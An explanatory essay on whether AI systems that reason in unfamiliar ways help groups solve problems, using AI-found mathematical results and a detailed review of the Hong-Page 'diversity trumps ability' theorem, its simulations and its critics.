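# What unfamiliar machine reasoning adds to problem solving, and whether people can check it

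## What does it mean for a machine to think differently, and why would that help?

Cognitive diversity means that members of a group differ in how they represent a problem and search for solutions. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science and economists have asked whether such differences help groups of people find better answers. AI systems now work on the same problems, and some reach answers by routes no person had tried. People then have to decide whether those answers are right.

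In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave a 60-year-old unsolved number theory problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI. From a single prompt, the model produced a proof using a method that specialists had never seen applied to this kind of problem. Price thought it looked right and sent it to a friend, who alerted experts. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the raw text was poor, and the experts had to extract the argument before they could accept it.

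The problem, number 1196 in a catalogue of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For each such set, take the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all its members *a*. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that this sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. The best upper bound anyone had proved for sets with very large members was about 1.399.

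*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method that the model's output suggested. The method starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors until it reaches 1. Each number in this chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the random rule makes the chain pass through each *a* with a probability close to 1/(*a* log *a*), the conjecture follows.

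The argument depends on the rule for choosing what to divide by. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The new rule takes its probabilities from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory. It divides 12 by 3 about 44% of the time, and by 2 or 4 about 28% of the time each. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one."

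### Alien by degrees

Samuli Reijula, a philosopher of science at the University of Helsinki, describes the AI systems now entering research as "alien intelligences", though he grants that not everyone likes the phrase. It is misleading if it suggests a mind with nothing in common with ours. A machine can also outperform people without seeming alien, as pocket calculators have done at multiplication for decades. A solver can be more or less unfamiliar in how it represents a problem, what it tries next, or where it goes wrong.

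The Erdős proof is a fairly mild case on the first two counts. Physics World notes that the model did not start from Erdős's own framing of the problem, as people had. But the formula it used was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics, and specialists could follow the argument once somebody had cleaned it up.

Unfamiliar errors may be harder to deal with. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that a human proof usually shows where its author had difficulty, for example through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers can see where to slow down. AI-written proofs often spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the novel part, and a very polished one can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A referee's knowledge of where people tend to make mistakes is less useful when the author is a machine.

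Reijula's project *Scientist in the loop*, or SCI-AI, examines when collaboration between people and AI succeeds in solving scientific problems and when it fails. It began in June 2026 with a grant from the European Research Council. According to its official summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, nobody can answer this question yet because nobody has systematically studied problem solving in laboratories that use AI. The project combines philosophical analysis and computer models with fieldwork in three such laboratories, including a "self-driving" biology lab. A related Finnish grant, which runs to 2029 according to Research.fi's *Scientist in the loop*, also covers whether automated discoveries improve scientific understanding at all.

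### Which kind of diversity

The argument that diversity helps problem solving concerns only cognitive diversity. Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023), in *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, call a group cognitively diverse when its members differ in, for example, disciplinary background, skills, or the strategies they use to explore a common field. A group is demographically diverse when its members differ in social position (gender, class, ethnicity, nationality). It has value diversity when they hold different social and political values or speak for different interests. Demographic differences sometimes bring cognitive ones, since people draw on their experience when they reason, but Rolin and colleagues stress that this does not happen automatically.

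An AI system has no class background or nationality in the ordinary sense, so if its being different makes a group better at solving problems, the difference has to be in how it thinks.

### Problem solving as search

Researchers who model the benefits of cognitive diversity usually treat problem solving as search over a landscape, meaning the set of possible solutions to a problem together with the value of each. Each solution is like a point on a map, with its value as the height. The solver starts at one point, cannot see the whole map, and moves by a heuristic, which is a rule for choosing which solutions to try next from the current one. The solver stops when the heuristic finds nothing higher. If a better solution exists elsewhere, the solver has stopped at a local optimum.

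Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, gives a kitchen example in *Making the Difference* (2007). A cook finds their butternut squash soup bland and turns to an enormous spice rack. The cook sniffs the cumin, notices the curry next to it, and decides on curry. If the rack had been arranged by colour, the jar next to the cumin might have held cinnamon.

Each possible seasoning is a point on the landscape, and its taste is its height. The cook's heuristic is to try the jars next to the current choice. Suppose curry tastes better than anything in the neighbouring jars. The cook stops there, even if cinnamon with a little chilli would have made a better soup. A second cook, who arranges spices by colour, has different jars next to the curry, so they can take over the soup and keep improving it.

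Page calls the arrangement of the rack a perspective, meaning the solver's representation of the possible solutions. The perspective determines which solutions are next to each other, and the heuristic determines where the solver looks among them. A local optimum therefore depends on the solver as well as the problem. One cook may be unable to improve a soup that another cook can.

Something similar seems to have happened with primitive sets. Alexeev and colleagues point out that the old rule of dividing by the largest prime suits a wider class of sets, for which the conjectured bound fails by a factor of about 1.78. In hindsight, they say, this helps explain why it was useful to abandon the rule. Applying it more skillfully would probably not have been enough.

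How common dead ends are depends on how the parts of a solution interact. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, review a family of models in which a solution has *N* elements and a number *K* sets how far they depend on one another. When *K* is near zero, the problem is smooth, and a solver can reach the best solution by improving one element at a time. As *K* rises towards half of *N*, the problem becomes rugged, and solvers who accept only improvements get stuck. A different solver adds little on a smooth problem. On a rugged one, according to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, members of a diverse group set off in many directions from the same starting point and are less likely to get stuck at the same time or in the same place. One drawback is that many of those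 directions lead nowhere. Lu Hong and Page developed this idea into a formal model in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), whose title states its best-known result.

Wider search is not the only way in which diversity can help. Philosophers and modellers also describe these:

- **Slower agreement.** Smaldino and colleagues argue that groups settle on better solutions when something keeps alternatives alive for longer, at the cost of time.
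- **Averaging of errors.** When people estimate a number, their mistakes partly cancel. Page shows that the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. For seven forecasters of the 2005 American football draft, that was 137.3 minus 102.9, or 34.4.
- **Mutual criticism.** People with different assumptions can notice biases that a uniform group shares and so overlooks.

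Discovery by search matters most for a machine that reasons in unfamiliar ways. Averaging works on estimates but not on proofs. Criticism and delay can help a group choose better among the candidate solutions it already has, but somebody must first come up with them.

### Finding, verifying, understanding

A person who solves a hard problem usually finds the answer, verifies it and understands it at about the same time. With AI, these have begun to happen separately, and the Jacobian conjecture is an unusually clear example.

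The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity computed from the formulas, the Jacobian determinant, is nowhere zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map cannot merge distant points either, and that polynomials can always undo it. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables in a post on X that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls very casual. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

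Verifying the counterexample takes a short calculation. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Their entry is dated the same day as the announcement. Neither check required knowing how the model found the formulas.

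Understanding the counterexample took separate work. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog, describes the raw example as looking like a "massive miracle" because well over a thousand coefficients have to cancel, far more than the number of coefficients one can adjust in a map of that degree. The post then rebuilds the map from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, which accounts for the three points. Tao admits, though, that he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

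The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by Fortune (2026), says that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" well enough that you could work out the result again from the idea. For example, if someone claimed that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard could reject the claim without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is never even. A calculator would also show that the claim is wrong, but Buzzard's reason applies to every pair of odd numbers.

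AI systems can also find answers without verifying them. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that they can increasingly guess the answers to very complex questions with nothing resembling a proof. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that a substantial number do not yet have an expert vouching for them. A proof can also be verified without being understood. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 passed several proof checkers, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it is 17 million lines of code long.

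### Two conditions

A different solver helps a group only if it finds good answers that the others miss and the group can recognise those answers as better than its own. Even a brilliant AI system will get stuck in the same places as the rest of the group if it thinks the way they do. If a system produces new answers that nobody can tell from mistakes, the group has more to read but no better basis for choosing an answer.

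Being different does not by itself satisfy the first condition. In Page's example, someone trying to improve a car's fuel efficiency will probably have useful ideas if they think about the weight of its parts, but probably won't if they think about the parts' colour, however original that is. He concludes that organisations that invite new perspectives also need a way to identify the useful ones.

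That method is the second condition, and theories of group problem solving often take it for granted. According to Smaldino and colleagues, a core assumption of the models they review is that individuals will agree on the quality of any particular solution. People in real groups may disagree. *The more the merrier?*, an experimental study of group decisions, found that large groups may be no better than small ones on complex problems of low demonstrability, where someone with the right answer cannot easily show the others that it is right.

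Price's group met both conditions, though no single member did. The model supplied an approach that specialists had missed for sixty years. Price could not assess it, but his friend Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, saw enough in it to call in people who could. They rewrote the proof, and the AI company Math Inc. checked a version of it with the proof assistant Lean. If the same text had been posted on a forum with no number theorists, it might have become one of the proofs Tao describes that nobody has vouched for.

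The two conditions can also conflict. A solver whose habits differ more from its colleagues' is more likely to get past the point where they are stuck, but their experience is less help in judging its answer. The Jacobian counterexample avoided this problem because a short calculation can verify it, however it was found. No such calculation exists for a new scientific theory or a city's transport plan, so the group has to judge the answer some other way.

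## What does the "diversity trumps ability" model show?

Scott Page began this work for fun in the winter of 1995, while teaching economics at the California Institute of Technology. He wrote a computer model in which solvers who encoded a hard problem in different ways worked on it together, according to Bloomberg View's *computer models say that diversity helps companies* (2017). Hong and Page's *Diversity and Optimality* (1998) reports, from a general version of the model, that diverse solvers of limited ability can together find the best solution to a difficult problem, and that a group with mixed abilities tends to do better than a group of highly able solvers.

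*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* made its title claim famous, and Hong and Page sum it up there as "diversity trumps ability". The claim is more surprising than the idea that several limited solvers can do well together. The paper introduces it with a hiring decision. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants on a hard kind of problem, and their scores range from 60% to 90%. It must then decide whether to hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants picked at random. Earlier research suggested that 20 strong applicants would beat the single best one, because more people search more of the possible solutions, but it offered little help in choosing between the two groups.

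There are two models of this idea. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) points out that most of the intuitive explanations rely on a model from *Problem solving by heterogeneous agents* (Hong and Page, 2001). In that model, a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and a heuristic reverses some of them. For example, the heuristic "reverse the last one" turns yes-no-yes into yes-no-no. The simulation results published in 2004 come from a simpler model, in which the solutions lie on a ring.

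### Searching a ring

Hong and Page put 2,000 possible solutions on a ring, numbered clockwise, and give each a random value between 0 and 100. Neighbouring values are unrelated, so a solution with a value of 97 may be next to one with a value of 4. A solver starts somewhere on the ring and tries to find the highest value it can.

All solvers represent the problem as the same ring, so in Page's terms they share a perspective and differ only in their heuristics. A heuristic is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the points 1, 4 and 11 places ahead of its current position. Because order matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

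Suppose the ring had only 200 points and this solver started at point 194. It would check point 195 first. If that were no higher, it would stay at 194 and check point 198. If 198 were higher, it would move there and check the point 11 places further on, which is point 9 because the numbering restarts after 200. After the last step on its list, the solver returns to the first, and it stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher point from where it is.

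A solver that starts from the same point on the same ring always stops at the same place. Hong and Page can therefore run each solver from all 2,000 points and average the values at which it stops. In the model, a solver's "ability" is only this average.

The members of a group search in turn. The first searches until it gets stuck, the second starts from that point, and so on. After the last member, the first tries again. The search ends when no member can find an improvement, so the group can stop only at a local optimum shared by all its members. The group's score is again the average final value over all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page also tried letting the members search simultaneously, and this did not seem to change their findings.

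### The original comparison

For each ring, Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 solvers by score. They formed one group from the ten best and another from ten solvers picked at random. Over 50 trials, the groups of top solvers averaged 92.56 and the random groups averaged 94.53. They then repeated the comparison with larger groups and with steps of up to 20, which allow 6,840 possible solvers.

| Group size | Longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers | Gap | Diversity of best group | Diversity of random group |
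|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 | 74% | 94% |

Diversity here is the share of positions at which two members' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in the group. By this measure, (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are completely different, although they contain the same steps.

In the main comparison, the random group's advantage is about 2%. In one representative run, the 1,320 solvers' individual scores ranged only from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 individually and reached 93.2 together, while ten random ones averaged 85.6 individually and reached 94.7 together. Working as a group added about six points for the best solvers and nine for the random ones, while choosing members at random instead of by score added 1.5 points to the group's result.

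The published gap for groups of 20 is less than one point. But in slides that compare the best 20 solvers with 20 random ones, Page writes that the diverse group wins "almost always", and "by a substantial margin".

The phrase "almost always" is fair, though. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the simulation with groups of nine and ran it on 1,000 random rings. The groups of best solvers averaged 92.53 and the random groups 94.82, and the random group won in 97.6% of the runs.

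The random group wins because its members have a greater variety of steps between them. On one ring that Grim and colleagues report, the nine best solvers all used steps 4 and 12, and the group had only five different steps in total (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12). Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the model with groups of ten and found that nearly half of the random groups had all twelve steps.

A solver with three steps gets stuck at any point that is higher than the three points it can check, which on a random ring is one point in four. A group with five different steps gets stuck at roughly one point in six, and a group with all twelve at one in thirteen. The high scorers are good at finding high points on this particular ring, but they tend to get stuck at the same ones.

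### A ring of six points

A much smaller ring shows the same effect with numbers that one can check by hand. Let points 1 to 6 have the values 10, 40, 20, 60, 30 and 90. Solver A always looks one point ahead, and solver B looks two points ahead. From point 1, the search goes as follows:

- A alone checks point 2, worth 40, and moves there. Point 3 is worth only 20, so A stops with 40.
- B alone checks point 3, worth 20, and moves there. It then moves to point 5, worth 30. Two places further on is point 1 again, worth 10, so B stops with 30.
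- In a relay, A moves to point 2 and gets stuck at 40. B takes over there, moves to point 4, worth 60, and then to point 6, worth 90. Neither solver can improve on that, and it is the best point on the ring.

The other starting points give the following final values.

| Starting point | Its value | A alone | B alone | A and B in relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
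| 3 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | | 63.3 | 60 | 90 |

The order of the solvers does not matter here. If B starts from point 1, it gets stuck at point 5, and A then moves from there to point 6. A's local optima are points 2, 4 and 6, and B's are points 5 and 6, so point 6 is the only place where both get stuck. When solvers share several local optima, their order can determine where they end up.

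If a second copy of A replaces B, the copy starts where the first A stopped, looks one point ahead, and finds nothing better. Any number of copies of A therefore still averages 63.3. Someone who chose A's partner by individual score would pick another A and gain nothing, even though B, which scores lower than A on its own, would add 26.7 points to the group's average.

Hong and Page draw a similar conclusion about people. How much someone adds to a group depends on who else is in it, and how differently that person thinks from the others may matter more than how well they would do alone.

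### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to any finite set of solutions with a single best one, whether or not the solutions form a ring. A solver is simply a rule that assigns a stopping point to each starting point. Hong and Page assume that:

1. No solver ever stops at a worse solution than the one it started from, and restarting a solver where it stopped changes nothing.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
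3. For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it.
4. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

A and B meet all these conditions. Neither moves to a lower value, and neither reaches 90 from point 1. B can improve on points 2 and 4, A can improve on point 5, and either can improve on points 1 and 3. A has the higher average. The mathematician Abigail Thompson found in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the original statement omitted another necessary condition, that no two points have the same value.

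The theorem assumes random draws from this pool, in which every solver has some chance of coming up and the same one can come up many times. Under these assumptions, with probability one there are two numbers, *N*₁ and a larger *N*, such that a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the best *N*₁ solvers from a separate draw of *N*.

Coin tosses can illustrate how the proof works. Suppose we form a random group of ten by tossing a fair coin ten times, adding solver A for each heads and solver B for each tails. The group will almost certainly contain both solvers, because the chance of ten identical results is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. A group with both solvers always reaches 90.

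Hong and Page extend this to any pool with a simple bound. Let *m* be the probability of drawing the rarest solver. For any solution except the best, some solver can improve on it, so the chance that *n* randomly drawn solvers all get stuck there is at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If there are |*X*| solutions in all, the chance that the group shares any such dead end is at most

(|*X*| − 1)(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

For ten tosses on the six-point ring, this bound is 5 in 1,024. It shrinks quickly as *n* grows, and Hong and Page use it to show that, with probability one, a growing random group will always find the best solution once it is large enough.

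If we toss the coin 40 times and choose the ten best solvers from the results, we will almost certainly get ten copies of A, because 40 tosses produce about 20 As on average and fewer than ten only about once in 3,000 attempts. Together, the ten copies score 63.3. In any other pool, a large enough draw also contains enough copies of the best solver to fill the group. The best solver doesn't always succeed alone, and adding copies of it doesn't change that, so the random group scores higher.

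*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a shorter proof. The proof pairs the best solver with another that can improve on a solution where the best solver gets stuck. This pair does better than any number of copies of the best solver, and a large enough random group will contain both solvers. On the six-point ring, the pair is A and B.

The exact copies arise because the set of solutions is finite. Hong and Page say that in a more general version of the model, under reasonable conditions, the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. They conclude that as the pool of solvers grows, the very best ones must become more alike.

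### What is proved and what is simulated

Hong and Page proved that suitable group sizes exist, but not that groups of ten, or of any other particular size, will show the effect. Their method of proof can require enormous numbers. For a pool as large as the one on the ring, with 1,320 equally likely solvers and 2,000 solutions, the bound on shared dead ends stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the random group has about 10,000 members. Filling a group of that size with copies of the best solver, using the method in the proof, would require drawing about 26 million solvers. Much smaller groups might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this or show how large the random group's advantage will be.

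Reijula and Kuorikoski accept the proof but call the result "a relatively weak existence claim". They think nobody can responsibly use it to decide how to put together a real group, where the numbers are finite and someone has to weigh expertise against diversity.

The simulation does use groups of a practical size. Each of the 1,320 solvers occurs only once, so the ten best are all different, though their lists are similar. The random group usually outperforms the ten best, but not always.

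The theorem does not strictly apply to the ring of 2,000 points. It requires that for every solution except the best, at least one solver can find a better one, but no solver on the ring can look more than 12 points ahead. On average, about 154 of the 2,000 points are higher than all of the next 12. If a search reached one of them, all 1,320 solvers working together would be stuck there. Thompson notes that the simulation does not generally meet the theorem's assumptions, as do Grim and colleagues.

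The theorem can still help explain the simulation, which is how Hong and Page present it. In both, the high scorers resemble one another and get stuck in the same places. But the evidence that ten random solvers can beat the ten best comes from simulation, and the rings in the original comparison were completely random. Critics have objected to both the theorem and the simulation, and later versions of the model do not always favour the random group.

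Some writers still cite the theorem for much more than this. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), which argues for groups of diverse AI agents, credits Hong and Page with proving that on a sufficiently difficult problem, cognitively diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups". The theorem gives no reason to expect this of a group of a given size. Its "best" solvers are also only those with the highest average performance on a single problem, and most people mean more than that by an expert.

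The theorem and the simulation also both assume that every solver reads the true value of every point it checks. When B hands over point 6, A sees that it is worth 90 and that the next point is worth 10, so A stays at point 6. Solvers therefore never mistake a poor solution for a good one or disagree about which of two solutions is better. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* criticises the model's reliance on this "oracle assumption". A can use B's discovery without knowing how B looks for solutions, because A can read the discovery's value directly. Liam Price had no such value to read when GPT-5.4 Pro gave him its proof about primitive sets.

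## Which criticisms of the model hold, and what do they imply for adding an AI?

Page wrote in *The Difference* (2007) that the claim that diversity trumps ability is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, argues that the mathematics does not support this. In her view, the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it and trivial once corrected. She also objects that it requires identical copies of each solver, and that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Later critics mostly accept the simulation's result but doubt that its best solvers have anything that should be called ability.

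### Ties

Thompson's counterexample has four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver stops.

| Starting solution | Its value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | *d* | *c* | *b* |
| *b* | 2 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 2 | *c* | *c* | *b* |
| *d* | 3 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

As originally worded, the theorem requires only that for each solution except the best, at least one solver moves away from it. Hong and Page took this to mean that the solver finds an improvement. Here, solver 2 moves from *b* to *c* and solver 3 moves from *c* to *b*, but both solutions are worth 2. All three solvers together average 2.5, the same as solver 1 alone, so no group can do better than solver 1.

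Thompson's objection is correct but does little to weaken the model. Thompson closes the gap it identifies by requiring that no two solutions have the same value. Page argued in 2015 that the gap is easy to close, and Grim and colleagues agree. They add that Page's 2007 book already contained an assumption that closes it.

Romaniega found a similar problem with ties between solvers. Two solvers can tie for best even if all solutions have different values, though Hong and Page wrote that there must then be a single best solver. For example, there might be four solutions worth 10, 40, 50 and 100. One solver stays at 10 and at 40 but moves from 50 to 100, while another moves from either 10 or 40 to 50 and stays there. Both average 62.5. Together they reach 100 from every starting point, so no other group can beat them. The theorem still holds because it also assumes a single best solver. But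 if two solvers tie for first place, a group of top scorers can be diverse too.

### Fifty solvers from a pool of six

Thompson's main objection is to the content of the repaired theorem. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws give a group of fifty that almost certainly includes all six solvers, since the chance that some face never comes up is about 1 in 1,500. Ten thousand throws give roughly 1,700 copies of each solver, so the best fifty are all copies of solver 1.

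As in the example with coin tosses, the mixed group always finds the best solution and the copies of the best solver sometimes fail. Both facts follow almost directly from the assumptions, so Thompson calls the theorem little more than a restatement of its hypotheses. Romaniega adds that a large enough random group will also contain the best solver. The theorem is therefore comparing the best solver alone with the best solver plus helpers, which is a much easier comparison for the random group to win than one between lower scorers and high scorers.

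The theorem is also a poor fit for hiring. Page had applied it to an employer choosing 200 people from a pool of thousands. Thompson says that to use the theorem, the employer would have to clone each applicant many times and be willing to hire tens of thousands of the clones. Without cloning, an employer can't pick fifty workers from six applicants. And if ten copies of one algorithm painted a house, they would all paint the same wall, which ten people are unlikely to do.

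Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that Thompson's remaining objections do not significantly undermine political theorists' use of the result, and Grim and colleagues agree with him. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. But the theorem's proof is still as simple as Thompson says.

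Hong and Page's result is simple, but it can still correct a mistake. In *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, Mayo-Wilson says it refutes the idea that the best team must, as a matter of logic, consist of the best individuals. He guesses that a random selection of professional basketball players in 2003 would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, then the best player in the league, because the random players would have passed to one another and at least one would have defended.

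### Randomness or coverage?

The simulation doesn't depend on clones, so it needs a separate objection. Thompson reproduced its result, and so did an independent replication, *[Re] Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers* (2022), whose full title adds "most of the time". But Thompson disputes that diversity explains the random group's success. In one of her runs with steps of up to 20, the ten best solvers had a total diversity of 120 by Hong and Page's measure, and a sample random group had 131, out of a maximum of 135. She argues that if diversity were the explanation, groups that score 135 should do better still. She built several, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

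She concludes that the simulation shows that random choices often improve an algorithm, which computer scientists have long known. She also notes that Hong and Page's measure of diversity counts the positions at which two solvers' lists disagree, so one could just as well call it hostility. The same reasoning would then imply that employers should hire people who dislike one another.

Grim and colleagues answer that Hong and Page measured the wrong thing. Hong and Page's measure counts the same steps in a different order as diversity, so a group of ten can score the full 135 with as few as ten of the twenty possible steps, while a random group has about sixteen on average. Grim and colleagues think coverage is a better measure. Coverage is the share of all available heuristics, or on the ring, of all possible steps, that at least one member of the group has.

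In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues tested this by building groups for coverage. They picked the first solver at random, then chose later members to repeat as few steps as possible. These groups did better than random ones on every kind of ring tested. If randomness were the advantage, removing most of it should not have helped. Daniel Singer developed this reply to Thompson further in 2019.

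Thompson's explanation therefore fails, but the reply also makes the original result less impressive. Reijula and Kuorikoski point out that a group with every possible step searches everything within its reach before it stops. Nearly half of the random groups on the original ring have every possible step, and another 41% lack only one. A group of top scorers has few steps, and however well they suit the ring, the group cannot match an exhaustive search.

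Coverage also gives a rule for judging a new member. If a group is stuck because none of its steps leads anywhere higher, a newcomer can move it on only with a step that nobody else has. A newcomer who has the same steps in an unusual order leaves the group where it is.

### Ability that carries over

Grim and colleagues think that an expert must have portable ability, meaning skill that carries over from one problem to others of the same type. For example, someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's. Solvers on random rings have almost no portable ability. On one ring, all nine of the best solvers had steps 4 and 12 in their lists, but neither step was in the lists of the nine best solvers on either of the next two rings. Grim and colleagues suggest calling such solvers the luckiest instead of the best.

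They smoothed the ring so that ability would carry over from one problem to another. They gave random heights to only some of the points and joined these with straight slopes. With a smoothing factor of 5, for example, the random heights are five places apart on average. They then compared groups of nine using steps of up to 12, as before. The table combines figures from the two versions of their paper.

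| Smoothing factor | Correlation between solvers' scores on two such rings | Top solvers with step 1 | Top solvers with step 12 | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 22% | 27% | Random |
| 1 | 0.89 | 100% | 33% | Random |
| 2 | 0.96 | 100% | 62% | Random |
| 4 | 0.98 | 100% | 96% | About equal |
| 6 | 0.98 | 99% | 100% | Best |
| 8 | 0.98 | 99% | 100% | Best |

On a smoothed ring, a solver can use a step of 1 to climb a slope without overshooting the top, and a step of 12 to jump across a valley. Both steps are useful on any ring of the same kind, so the same solvers keep doing well. Above a smoothing factor of about 4, groups of these solvers beat random groups, but only slightly. At a factor of 6, they score 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lead roughly a sixth as large as the random groups' lead on the original ring.

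Grim and colleagues suggest that diverse groups win mainly where it is doubtful that the best solvers are experts. Their own figures only partly support this. At smoothing factors of 1 and 2, a solver's score on one ring predicts its score on another very well, yet random groups still beat groups of the best solvers. Ability that carries over from one ring to another seems to be necessary for the experts to win in this model, but it isn't enough.

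The number of available methods also matters. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers win when the longest possible step is 12, but random groups win once it reaches 24. Grim and colleagues offer a very rough "rule of three", by which random groups do better when the longest step is at least about three times the smoothing factor. They think this is partly because the best solvers share the few steps that work well on a given kind of ring. A larger pool therefore contains more steps that none of them has, and a random group picks up more of these.

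Group size also affects the outcome, with smaller groups favouring the best solvers and larger ones favouring random solvers. The way the group works matters too, although Hong and Page thought it did not. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search at once from the same point, then all continue from the best point anyone found. If the longest step is more than 10, a tournament gives random groups a strong advantage on a much wider range of rings than a relay does.

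### Stairways and strings

Reijula and Kuorikoski agree that no one can be an expert on a random ring. In *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022), they added a "stairway", a series of rising values that a solver can climb only with the right steps. For example, a stairway might run from point 1 to points 6, 18 and 23, which requires steps of both 5 and 12. They consider a task more complex when its stairway requires more different steps.

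The best solvers clearly outperform random groups when groups are small and the stairway needs few steps, but random groups do slightly better when groups are large and it needs many. On a three-step stairway, the best solvers' advantage shrinks as groups grow and disappears above about ten members. By then, new members of the top group have mostly been adding steps it already had, while the random group has nearly every step.

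Reijula and Kuorikoski also simulated the older model, in which heuristics reverse yes-or-no decisions. Once they randomised the starting point and the order of the heuristics, random groups and groups of top scorers did equally well. This is due to a peculiarity of the model, which is that reversing a decision twice restores it. A solver with four heuristics can therefore reach at most 16 solutions, even if the problem has a million. A fifth heuristic raises this to 32, but the gain is small because the best of 16 random values already averages about 94, and the best of 32 about 97.

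In this model, each new member adds less on average than the last. The chance that the newest member adds more than the previous one did is 23% in a group of three and 12% in a group of eight. A member who joins late and has unusual methods may still be the most valuable in the group, but the model gives no reason to expect this.

These results are a reason to be cautious about either accepting or rejecting the slogan, because which group wins depends on details of the model that have no obvious counterpart in a laboratory or an office. Nearly all of this evidence comes from closely related models of search. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf remarks that researchers have rarely studied diversity and ability in radically different frameworks, and develops one for small groups answering yes-or-no questions.

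### When clones exist

Thompson objects to applying the theorem to people because algorithms can duplicate each other exactly and people can't. With AI systems, copying is routine, since anyone with access to a model can run it many times. An employer can't hire fifty copies of the best job applicant, but someone with access to six models and a budget for fifty runs can spend them all on the model with the highest average score or divide them among the six.

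So the objection that nobody can clone the solvers is no longer convincing. The assumption that copies add nothing is harder to defend. It holds for a program that always does the same thing from the same starting point, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can take different routes. Romaniega adds that one copy could carry on where another left off, or copies could divide the work. He imagines being able to create helpers for an extremely hard mathematical problem. Most people would rather have 100 copies of Terence Tao than one, but under the theorem's assumptions the other 99 would add nothing.

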